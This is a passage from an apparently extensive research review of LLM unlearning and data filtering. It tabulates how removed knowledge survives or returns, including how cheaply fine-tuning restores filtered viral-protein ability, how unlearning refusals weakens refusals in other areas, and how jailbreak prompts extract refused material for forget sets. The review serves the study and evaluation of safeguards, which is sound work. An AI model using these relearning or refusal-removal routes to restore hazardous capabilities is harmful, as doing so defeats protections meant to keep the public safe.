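The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. SimNPO is a simpler variant of NPO, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own outputs after making the unwanted words less likely.

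| Version of the model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before any of this training | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers along with most of the helpful ones. RMU kept more of the helpful answers, but it separated them from the harmful ones only half as well as a model never trained on the harmful half of the data. A model can therefore learn the harmless uses without the harmful ones, but these methods could not produce that result once a model had learned both. RMU did better on larger models, with separation rising from 0.26 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.53 on a 32-billion-parameter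 one.

How well a concept separated depended more on the concept and the model than on the method. On Llama, all four methods did best on encryption, social engineering and telecommunications. Automation was among the three worst concepts there, but among the three best for most methods on the smallest Qwen model. A concept that separates cleanly in one model may therefore not do so in another.

Kale and Harris acknowledge that their texts may exaggerate or hide the difficulty. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method might tell them apart by style. They also left out subjects such as bioterrorism, which they considered inherently malicious. Finally, they trained the models on the harmful text just before removing it, and removing such recently learned knowledge may not resemble removing knowledge that a model absorbed throughout pretraining.

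### Narrow changes to refusals

Narrow unlearning can also affect how a model behaves in other domains. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearning refusals rather than knowledge. The team wanted models to answer requests in one area that they would normally decline, as a specialized application might require, so they collected each model's refusals in that area and used NPO to make those refusals less likely.

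The table gives the percentage of test prompts each model refused, with MMLU accuracy in the last column. The team's "Safety" category contained prompts from several public tests of harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals unlearned | Cybersecurity | Safety | Toxicity | Bias | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.0 | 94.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 59.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Cybersecurity | 6.0 | 64.0 | 99.0 | 94.5 | 59.4 |
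| Mistral-7B | Safety | 10.0 | 36.6 | 96.5 | 39.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 93.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cybersecurity | 10.0 | 91.0 | 100 | 94.5 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | 13.0 | 18.3 | 71.0 | 62.0 | 71.5 |

Unlearning safety refusals lowered cybersecurity refusals almost as much as unlearning cybersecurity refusals directly. Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had narrower effects, mainly on safety prompts in Mistral. Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Mistral before any unlearning. In an early layer, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the model's response to safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with all the other categories.

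This is only indirect evidence about removing knowledge. A model may use one mechanism to refuse many kinds of request, and earlier research suggests that a single internal direction controls much of this behavior. Virology and immunology share facts, but nothing suggests that a model's knowledge of both depends on a single mechanism. The almost unchanged MMLU scores also suggest that general knowledge survived. Developers who use unlearning should still check a model's refusals as well as its knowledge, including in areas they did not target.

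### Whether a broader cut costs more

A broader cut removes more harmless knowledge by design, as Shilov and colleagues' strict filter did. It is less clear whether a broader cut also does more damage outside its boundary, because none of these studies applied one method to a fact, a subfield and a domain in turn and measured the losses at each distance.

The size of the forget set seems to be a poor guide to how much harmless knowledge is lost. When Kale and Harris shrank the forget set but kept the same mix of concepts in the retain set, separation improved only slightly. They think even that improvement came from the larger share of harmless text in training. In Su and colleagues' experiment, every forget set had 50 passages, yet some subjects caused wider damage than others. These results concern the amount and content of the text. They can't show what happens when a developer widens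 the topic, because a large forget set can still cover one narrow topic.

In the refusal experiment, unlearning the more general category did more damage elsewhere, which hints that breadth matters. But the experiment compared only two categories, and some of the safety prompts may have belonged in other categories.

Differences between techniques make it harder to isolate the effect of how broadly knowledge is removed. Moving a subfield of biology into removable experts made Qwen3.5 lose much of its general knowledge of biology and medicine, while filtering medical tokens from the training data only slightly lowered biology scores. With filtering, the model still trains on everything that isn't filtered out. Unlearning changes weights that other subjects also use, so unlearning even a short list of facts can damage knowledge far from the target.

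Developers can limit that damage by choosing what goes into the retain set. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes sampling retained examples more often the closer they are to the forget set, because performance on those drops most. Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from the other categories to their training, which raised Qwen's cybersecurity refusals from 13% to 55%, still well short of the original 93%. For hazardous knowledge, however, retain text too close to the target can restore what was removed, as Li and colleagues found with RMU.

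## How easily removed knowledge is relearned

Training on retain text can restore removed knowledge by accident, and anyone who has a model's weights can restore it on purpose. Researchers disagree about whether removing knowledge more broadly makes it harder to restore. Casper and colleagues read the literature on filtering as favoring breadth, because filtering has had lasting effects when it removed whole areas of science but not when it removed niche topics. By contrast, Sondej and Yang argue that the more an unlearning method disturbs general knowledge, the more easily training on nearby text reverses it. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues suggests that breadth hardly matters, since removed knowledge took about equally long to relearn after weak and strict filtering. It returned much sooner after RMU.

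### Testing with facts the attacker never saw

Relearning tests can be misleading. If a model can recite removed facts after being fine-tuned on them, the facts may have been in the weights all along, or the fine-tuning may have taught them again. In 2024, Deeb and Roger introduced a stricter test that separates these explanations. The developer unlearns a set of facts and splits it at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. The attacker fine-tunes the model on $T$, then asks it about $V$. The facts have to be independent, so that $V$ can't be inferred from $T$. Any answers the attacker recovers must therefore have survived in the weights.

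The test approximates a demanding definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ is the original set of weights and $U(\theta)$ the set after unlearning, the answer is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, nobody could tell from the new weights which year was correct. No one can calculate this for a large model, so the accuracy on $V$ after the attack serves as an estimate.

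Deeb and Roger used four sets of questions. The first covered the years of twentieth-century events. The second came from WMDP, with overlapping and skill-based questions removed. The third consisted of MMLU subjects grouped into categories with little in common, and the attacker trained the model on four categories and tested it on a fifth. The fourth covered the birth years of invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model. For each set, the attacker trained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

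They unlearned the facts from Llama 3 8B with Gradient Difference, RMU or training on wrong answers, and allowed accuracy on retained knowledge to fall by at most 5%. They then calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or four-fifths of the original advantage over guessing. Fine-tuning still recovered most of the removed years even when the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%.

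### Why the facts come back together

The questions in $T$ contain no information about $V$, so training on them can't have retaught the model the answers to $V$. It can only have undone something that kept the model from giving those answers. Unlearning must therefore have suppressed the facts in both $T$ and $V$ through a shared change and left the facts themselves in the model.

This is a serious problem for a developer who removes a list of dangerous facts from a model. An attacker doesn't need to know the most dangerous fact on the list, because training the model on a few hundred less sensitive ones may be enough to bring that fact back.

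In the MMLU test, training on four groups of subjects restored knowledge of a fifth group, even though it had little in common with them. The recovery rate was high for a list of dates, hazardous knowledge and a mixture of academic subjects, which suggests that removing a broader range of knowledge gave little protection against relearning. But each test removed fewer than 800 facts, so even the MMLU test covered its many subjects thinly and removed none of them completely.

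Wording may be part of what connects the facts. Yoon and colleagues traced relearning mainly to shared sentence structure, whereas results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested shared topic. But structure can't fully explain Deeb and Roger's result, because they unlearned plain sentences and then trained on multiple-choice questions.

The invented birthdays were an exception. After Gradient Difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same attack, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. Experiments that first teach a model about invented authors or families may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

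Passing this test would not prove that a fact is gone. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so training on some facts might not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by unlearning some invented birthdays while training the model to keep others. Accuracy on the removed birthdays fell to 35%, but the attack quickly raised it to 83%. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it can't easily cover a skill such as coding.

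### Different methods on the same target

Some unlearning methods have longer-lasting effects than others, even when they remove the same knowledge. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) compares several methods after each has lowered WMDP accuracy to about 40%. The models regained accuracy at different speeds during short further training on the hazardous subject. The paper's own method, LOCUS, generally slowed recovery the most, but accuracy still rose substantially.

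Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, looked for the parts of a method that make the difference. They ran hundreds of small experiments, and in most of them relearning restored the knowledge immediately. The most useful change was to leave a weight alone if unlearning would push it in a direction that harms retained knowledge:

$$g = g_u \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,g_u\, g_r > 0\,\big]$$

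Here $g_u$ is the gradient for unlearning and $g_r$ the gradient for retaining other knowledge. The last factor is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they conflict, which cancels conflicting updates. MUDMAN also calculates $g_u$ on a copy of the model that has just trained on the forget set. The researchers suspect that this reactivates dormant knowledge, which ordinary unlearning can't locate. After the same relearning, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, the earlier method that trains a model to withstand fine-tuning.

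MUDMAN changes only selected weights, but its targets were two broad subjects, Python programming and molecular biology. This complicates the case for removing only specific facts. Sondej and Yang's results with CIR show the value of sparing general representations, but a developer may be able to spare them while removing a broad subject. The evidence for MUDMAN comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the team had not yet tried Deeb and Roger's test on it.

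*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar explanation in a different way. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's hidden states (the directions in which they vary most). Fine-tuning easily reverses these changes, while changes to the minor components last longer. CIR likewise avoids the dominant directions.

Further training on harmless data is an easier test for a removal method to pass. When Peleg and colleagues trained their models again on the retained questions, the facts that JensUn++ had removed did not return. That training included none of the removed facts, so the result is only weak evidence of how the method would hold up against a deliberate attack.

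### Forgetting that lasts because the model breaks

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify unlearning by whether it lasts and whether it damages other knowledge. Let $E(\theta, S)$ be the accuracy of a model with weights $\theta$ on a set of text $S$. With $\theta_0$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ for the original, unlearned and relearned models, the two quantities that matter are

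$$\Delta_u(S) = E(\theta_0, S) - E(\theta_u, S), \qquad \Delta_r(S) = E(\theta_0, S) - E(\theta_r, S).$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the forget set and the retain set, and reversible if $\Delta_r$ is close to zero on the forget set. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

The table shows results for Yi-6B on research abstracts and computer code. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. "Strong" updates had six times the learning rate of "gentle" ones.

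| Unlearning | Forget set after unlearning (%) | Forget set after relearning (%) | Retain set after unlearning (%) | Retain set after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, gentle gradient ascent | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 6 requests, strong gradient ascent | 36.3 | 70.5 | 36.1 | 58.7 |
| 100 requests, strong gradient ascent | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 50 requests, changing only influential weights | 37.8 | 46.9 | 55.9 | 58.3 |

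In the first three rows, the team retrained on the forget set itself, so some of the gain there may be new learning. The retain scores are better evidence that knowledge survived, because the forget set did not include the retained text. After gentle unlearning, training on the forget set raised retain accuracy from 6.2% to 65.0%, so the model must have kept that knowledge even while it appeared to have lost almost everything.

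Removing more material made forgetting last only when the updates were strong. With strong updates, the forgetting was largely reversible after six removal requests but not after a hundred, by which point the model was useless. With gentle updates, it was fully reversible even after a hundred. The model's hidden states differed even before any relearning. On the forget set, they had moved more than ten times as far from their original positions after a hundred requests with strong updates as after a hundred with gentle ones.

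The result in the last row is the closest the team came to the ideal, and they call it only "seemingly irreversible." To test it, they retrained the unlearned model on half of the retain set, without the removed text. This model had also lost almost ten points of accuracy on retained text. In their main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the forget set restored performance.

### Protein models trained without viruses

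Filtering should be harder to reverse, because a model that never learned something has no hidden copy of it to uncover. An attacker has to teach it the missing material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026, measures how hard this is. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied models trained on proteins instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model learns to fill in missing letters, and researchers can then use it to predict how a mutation affects a protein or which parts of the folded chain touch.

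The team trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They compared an unfiltered model with four nested filters. The narrowest filter removed proteins from virus families that infect humans. The second removed those from families that infect any organism with complex cells, the third removed those from all viruses, and the widest also removed closely related proteins from other organisms. This comparison gives unusually direct evidence about breadth because the technique stays the same while the target widens. The 3-billion-parameter model was too expensive to train with every filter, so the team used only the two widest.

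Filtering mainly hurt predictions on viral proteins, and the harm grew with model size. Removing all viral proteins from the training data raised the prediction loss on them by 0.006 in the smallest model and by 0.173 in the largest, which made the largest model's perplexity about 19% higher. Loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any size. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened because the unfiltered ones improved faster on viral proteins as they grew. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much on other proteins.

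The effect was also uneven across virus families. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, one accounted for about 78% of the added loss in the largest model. Filters that removed only some families left the others mostly unaffected.

The team fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins to restore the missing ability. The table gives results for models with 650 million parameters. Contact precision measures how well a model identifies distant parts of a chain that touch in the folded protein.

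| Proteins removed | Share of training sequences | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Contact precision after filtering, compared with no filter (points) | Contact precision after fine-tuning, compared with no filter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% | 0.102 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| All viruses | 0.88% | 0.125 | −1.7 | +1.9 |
| All viruses and close relatives | 4.8% | 0.161 | −3.6 | +0.2 |

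The widest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. With every filter, fine-tuning raised contact precision by more than filtering had lowered it. Filtering more widely therefore removed more ability but didn't prevent fine-tuning from restoring it.

The largest model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations each) of fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model's loss on the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. That costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour for an H100, a common data-center GPU. The 650-million-parameter model needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, or about $15, and the 150-million-parameter model needed less than half an exaFLOP. Fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for other proteins, but by far less than it improved predictions for viral proteins.

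Further training on measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, closed 63% of the largest filtered model's original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead.

The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design. It stopped training well short of the usual amount for that design, while the effect of filtering was still growing. The cost does not include finding suitable data, though suitable protein data is mostly public. The tests measured prediction, so they can't show how much the filter reduced the risk of misuse.

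### Why filtering looks more durable in language models

These results seem to contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered language models still lagged behind the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But the two attacks used similar amounts of computing. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations. The language models had 6.9 billion parameters and the attack used 305 million tokens, which gives about 13 exaFLOPs, close to the lower end of the range for the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack cost about $50.

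The two teams therefore disagree less about the facts than about what counts as durable. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with earlier safeguards, which were much weaker. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether the cost of restoring the knowledge would deter anyone, and $80 would not. If the cost rose in proportion to model size, restoring a model 100 times as large as their biggest would still cost less than $8,000. The cost rose faster than size between their smaller models, so the actual cost could be considerably higher.

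The largest protein model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens to recover, about three to four times as many as the language models received. With more text, the language models might also have recovered fully. That text could be harder to collect than protein sequences, though, because text about a hazard is scarcer.

The studies also measured success differently. The protein models had to predict the kind of sequence they had just trained on, while O'Brien and colleagues asked their models factual questions. Filtered language models have also recovered fully on a test more like the protein one. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned theirs until the average loss on the removed subject matched the unfiltered model's, and so did Rathi and Radford. The contrast may therefore come more from when researchers stopped the attacks and how they scored them than from any difference between text and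 proteins.

Almost any careful removal can look durable if the attacker has few enough resources. Roland and colleagues gave their attacker about half a million tokens per subject. With that amount, a model without its removable module resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model and much better than an unlearned one. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker and expect that even filtered models would partly recover with much more data or computing.

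It is also unclear whether removal is more durable in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover the removed knowledge, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. The larger protein models learned more from each fine-tuning step but also had more to regain. The results are hard to compare because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while the protein models all trained on the same amount of data.

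The breadth of removal may have its largest effect on what material an attacker has to supply. After unlearning, a sample of the removed facts may be enough to recover the others. After filtering, an attacker needs material about the missing subject, but not necessarily all of it. When Maiwald and colleagues left the most affected virus family out of the fine-tuning data, the other families recovered with about the same amount of fine-tuning. If a broad subject has been removed, an attacker could likewise try to restore only the dangerous part. This may be harder in a language model, which might have to relearn basic biology before it could learn virology, but none of these experiments tested that.

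### Published relearning costs

The table lists published figures for how much training it took to relearn removed knowledge, from the narrowest targets to the broadest. The studies used different models, measures and stopping points, so the table does not rank the levels or the methods. "Full" recovery means the model matched an unfiltered or original model on the study's own measure.

| Target | Study | Removal method | Further training | Outcome |
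|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Deeb and Roger | Gradient Difference, RMU or wrong answers | 628 of the removed facts | At least 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts from pretraining |
| Facts | Sondej and Yang | CIR, without retain-set training | 80% of the removed facts, 100 passes | 51% accuracy on the other biology facts (guessing scores 25%) |
| Text samples | Xu and colleagues | Gentle gradient ascent, 100 requests | The forget set | Full recovery on the forget set |
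| Subfield: hazardous biology | O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering | 305 million tokens, about $50 | Partial recovery |
| Subfield: viral proteins | Maiwald and colleagues | Filtering, 3 billion parameters | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, $47 to $79 | Full recovery |
| Subfield: hazardous biology | Jin and colleagues | REX on Qwen3.5 | 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, without the removed experts | Accuracy up from 32.4% to 63.0% (originally 83.2%) |
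| Several subjects, including virology | Roland and colleagues | Removable modules | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | About as resistant as filtering |
| Subfield: medicine | Rathi and Radford | RMU, document filtering, loss masking or token removal | 1, 1.5, 3 or 13 times as many tokens as RMU | Full recovery |
| Domain: biology | Shilov and colleagues | RMU, weak filter, strict filter or gradient masking | 13, 85, 92 or 92 million tokens of biology | Full recovery |

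## How removal is tested at each level

The relearning studies scored their models in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Tests run straight after removal have the same problem. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point to a case in which a model passed one test of unlearning and failed another. They worry that a company could publish only the results that make it look compliant. Comparison is difficult partly because researchers need different evidence to show that a domain, a subfield or a fact has been removed.

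### What an average can hide

Suppose a biology test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and a model answers all of them correctly. If it then forgets the facts behind $k$ of the questions and has to guess, its expected score is

$$1 - \frac{0.75\,k}{1000}.$$

Forgetting one fact lowers the score from 100% to 99.925%, so the test can't show whether the removal worked.

With a domain, an average can make removal look more complete than it is. Suppose the test covers ten fields equally, and the model has lost nine of them but still knows everything about ecology. Its expected score is

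$$\frac{9 \times 25\% + 100\%}{10} = 32.5\%.$$

Researchers have treated low scores as successes, such as the 31.2% that Zephyr-7B scored on the WMDP biology questions after RMU. A score like this could mean that the model kept a little knowledge in every field or all of its knowledge in one field, which would be much worse if that field were the dangerous one.

Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that results varied considerably between tasks, so success on one kind of test may not carry over to another.

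### Requirements for a domain, a subfield and a fact

A test of domain removal should cover every part of the subject and report a separate score for each. It should include easy questions, because a model that fails expert questions may still pass school-level ones. It also needs a comparison with a model that never trained on the subject, because such a model doesn't always score exactly 25%, the level expected from guessing on four-option questions. Models can answer some WMDP questions from the options alone. Training a small research model twice is affordable, but for a frontier model the comparison could cost as much as the original training run.

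When a subfield is removed, the test has to show where the loss of knowledge stops. That requires questions about closely related subjects as well as distant ones, as in the distance curves from RippleBench. General benchmarks are too coarse for this. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated test questions to look for harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed without much effect on standard scores. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer. Their method searches for weak spots, so this isn't the share of all harmless knowledge that the model lost.

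The neighboring questions should also resemble the target questions, or a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for a difference in forgetting. To avoid this, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs Hurricane Helene with Hurricane Milton, another major Atlantic storm of 2024, and matches each removed fact about one storm with a fact of the same type about the other.

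A fact needs a stricter standard, because one successful question is enough to reveal it. If each of 15 wordings had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one would work with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%.$$

A test of fact removal should count a fact as forgotten only if no wording of the question retrieves it, because the average success rate can be only 5% even when one wording works. The test should then check whether someone could infer the fact from what the model still knows.

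The table lists published ways to meet these requirements.

| Level | What the test has to check | Study | How the study checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The whole subject is missing | Shilov and colleagues | Average prediction loss on new articles about the subject |
| Domain | The model resembles one that never learned the subject | Roland and colleagues | Comparison with a model trained on text without the subject |
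| Subfield | The parent subject survives | Rathi and Radford | Medical exams alongside tests of biology and other subjects |
| Subfield | The loss fades with distance | Rinberg and colleagues | Questions on topics ranked by distance from the target |
| Fact | No wording reveals it | Peleg and colleagues | Direct, reverse and indirect questions, with 15 variants of each |
| Fact | No language reveals it | Shao and colleagues | Four wordings in each of ten languages |
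| Fact | Related facts don't imply it | Wei and colleagues | A second model tries to infer it from the facts that remain |
| Fact | It is gone from the weights | Deeb and Roger | Training on some removed facts, then questions about others |

Feng and colleagues found that some evaluations supply so much new information that they reteach the model during the test. The held-out facts in the last row also avoid this problem. The average loss in the first row can hide a field that removal left intact. A developer could avoid this by dividing the subject into fields before testing, as some researchers already do when they write forget sets.

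### The forget set decides what is removed

A developer may ask for the removal of "biosecurity," but an unlearning method works only from the text in the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate that text automatically from the name of a domain. GPT-4o-mini first divides the domain into ten subdomains. For each subdomain, it lists 20 points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. It then writes five short textbook chapters on each of the 800 points. The 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters form the forget set.

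The team compared this "textbook" set with three others: the expert-curated set that comes with WMDP, relevant passages that GPT-4o-mini picked from two large collections of training text, and key facts that GPT-4o-mini listed about a keyword. The table shows the results of using each set to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers. All scores are percentages, and guessing would score 25%.

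| Forget set | WMDP biology | College biology | College medicine | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 | 63.8 |
| Expert | 29.2 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 53.7 |
| Textbook | 37.7 | 73.4 | 59.9 | 58.1 |
| Filtered passages | 26.8 | 29.4 | 27.6 | 42.7 |
| Keyword facts | 67.2 | 74.8 | 62.4 | 63.7 |

The request was the same each time, but the four sets removed very different amounts of knowledge. The filtered passages removed nearly all the model's college biology and medicine, which was closer to removing the whole domain. The keyword facts removed almost nothing. The expert and filtered sets left WMDP scores only 2.4 points apart but college biology scores 28 points apart, so the two removals would have looked nearly the same to someone who checked only WMDP.

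The textbook set spared Llama's college biology score but lowered Mistral-7B's from 72.9% to 56.7%. The expert set lowered Mistral-7B's score less, to 69.7%. A developer therefore can't predict how broad a removal will be from the forget set alone and has to measure it on the specific model.

Zhu and colleagues also combine forgetting and retention into one number, the unlearning utility:

$$\mathcal{U} = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

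Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in the score on the removed subject, and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests. Losses in neighboring subjects hardly affect $S_r$. In the Llama experiment above, the filtered passages therefore had a higher utility than the textbook set (22.9 versus 21.4), even though they had erased the model's knowledge of college biology.

By this measure, the expert set did better than the textbook set in five of six comparisons on biology and four of six on cybersecurity, though three of its four leads on cybersecurity were less than one point. Carelessly collected text can do far more harm. Another team built a cybersecurity forget set by scraping websites and filtering the text by length and keywords. When Zhu and colleagues used it on Llama, two of three unlearning methods lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 75.3% to below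 7%.

For Harry Potter, the textbook set worked better than excerpts from the novels. This may be because a textbook states facts about the characters directly, while a novel spreads them over many scenes. More varied forget sets also generally led to better unlearning, and the sets became more repetitive when the team left out steps such as the division into subdomains.

### Forget sets from the model itself

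A forget set generated by another model may include material the target model never learned and omit material it did. Xu and colleagues, who formally defined domain-level and instance-level forgetting, therefore use the target model to generate the set. Their system, BiForget, does this differently at each level.

For a domain, the model first lists relevant concepts or characters, then writes questions, answers and passages about them. The system keeps only what a classifier assigns to the domain, and stops when new samples are too similar in meaning to those already collected to add much variety. A second stage looks for knowledge that ordinary prompts miss. It uses jailbreak prompts to get past refusals and keeps question-answer pairs in which the model assigns a high probability to even the least predictable words, a sign that it memorized them.

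For individual facts, the model only rewrites each statement in different words and styles. Xu and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. TOFU's questions follow fixed templates, which can lead a model to forget a phrasing instead of a fact. New variants often stopped adding anything after one round of rewriting. A domain has no such stopping point, so the developer has to decide when the coverage is good enough.

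On Harry Potter, BiForget's set was half the size of the official and textbook-style sets, more varied, and closer in subject to the domain's name. Relevance rose by about 20, but this figure is a distance on a two-dimensional map of the texts, which has no natural unit and can distort distances. More usefully, the team reports that on Harry Potter, WMDP and TOFU, its sets led to more thorough forgetting and less loss of general ability.

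A forget set drawn from the target model can contain only what the prompts elicit, so any knowledge they miss will also be missing from tests based on the set. For a hazardous subject, the second stage deliberately collects material that the model would normally refuse to provide, so the developer would have to keep the forget set secure.

### When multiple choice misleads

A model can choose the wrong letter on a multiple-choice test while still representing the right answer internally. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Circuits Updates* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had not undergone unlearning. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. Weakening a single internal feature linked to refusal raised accuracy to 93%, so the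 model still had the knowledge.

Something similar happens after unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on cybersecurity. They scored the WMDP questions in two ways. For a question $q$ with possible answers $a_1, \dots, a_4$, the usual test takes the letter that the model finds most likely after reading all four options, while the alternative removes the letters and compares the answers themselves:

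$$\text{usual: } \arg\max_i\; p(\text{letter}_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_4) \qquad\qquad \text{alternative: } \arg\max_i\; p(a_i \mid q)$$

Some of the models scored close to 25% on the usual test. But 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

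The study found two broad ways in which removal methods hide knowledge. With some methods, including those that looked most successful on multiple choice, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption of the model's internal computation. With others, the right answer forms partway through the model's layers, and later layers suppress it before it reaches the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR work this second way. When the researchers partly reversed the changes inside some of the models, suppressed answers ranked first again.

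Each kind of hiding requires a different test. If the subject's vocabulary triggers the disruption, testers need questions that avoid that vocabulary, like SUITE's indirect questions. If the model suppresses an answer at the last moment, testers have to check its probabilities or hidden states as well as the answer it gives.

Ranking the right answer first is a weaker ability than producing it unprompted, and a correct answer may sometimes rank first just because it reads better than the wrong ones. The unlearning experiments also cover only cybersecurity. Still, lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the results for 14 of 23 models.

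O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed the opposite pattern. They scored about chance when they had to complete the answer but well above chance on multiple choice. Multiple choice can therefore overstate the knowledge in a filtered model and understate it in an unlearned one, so comparing the two techniques on multiple choice tends to favor unlearning.

Prompts alone can also expose hidden knowledge. In the study behind Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), adversarial prompts recovered facts from TOFU's fictional biographies in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts on models fine-tuned to forget them. The rate was 87.5% on a model that had unlearned nothing. These figures come from 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*.

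### Traces in the weights

Researchers can also look for removed knowledge in the weights, without prompting the model. ConceptVectors (2025), a benchmark by Yihuai Hong and colleagues, does this for hundreds of ordinary concepts in two open models. The team looked for vectors in the weights that each make a group of related words more likely. For example, a vector for a sport might promote the names of its players and equipment. If unlearning erases the concept, that vector should change.

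Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly kept the model from using them. When the team damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge and became harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts. These results support the view that most unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it, and they don't depend on any particular wording or answer format.

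The approach probably suits concepts better than single facts. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that they usually had to alter many neurons before a model answered wrongly about a fact, and that most of those neurons represented related concepts. An evaluator who checks one vector could therefore miss a fact that the model can still retrieve in another way. Deleting all of these neurons would probably damage the related concepts too.

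Testing a model's weights requires access to them, which companies with private models seldom give to outsiders. Xue and colleagues also warn that a dishonest developer could exploit weaknesses in tests of either behavior or weights to make an incomplete removal look complete.

### Neighboring topics and other languages

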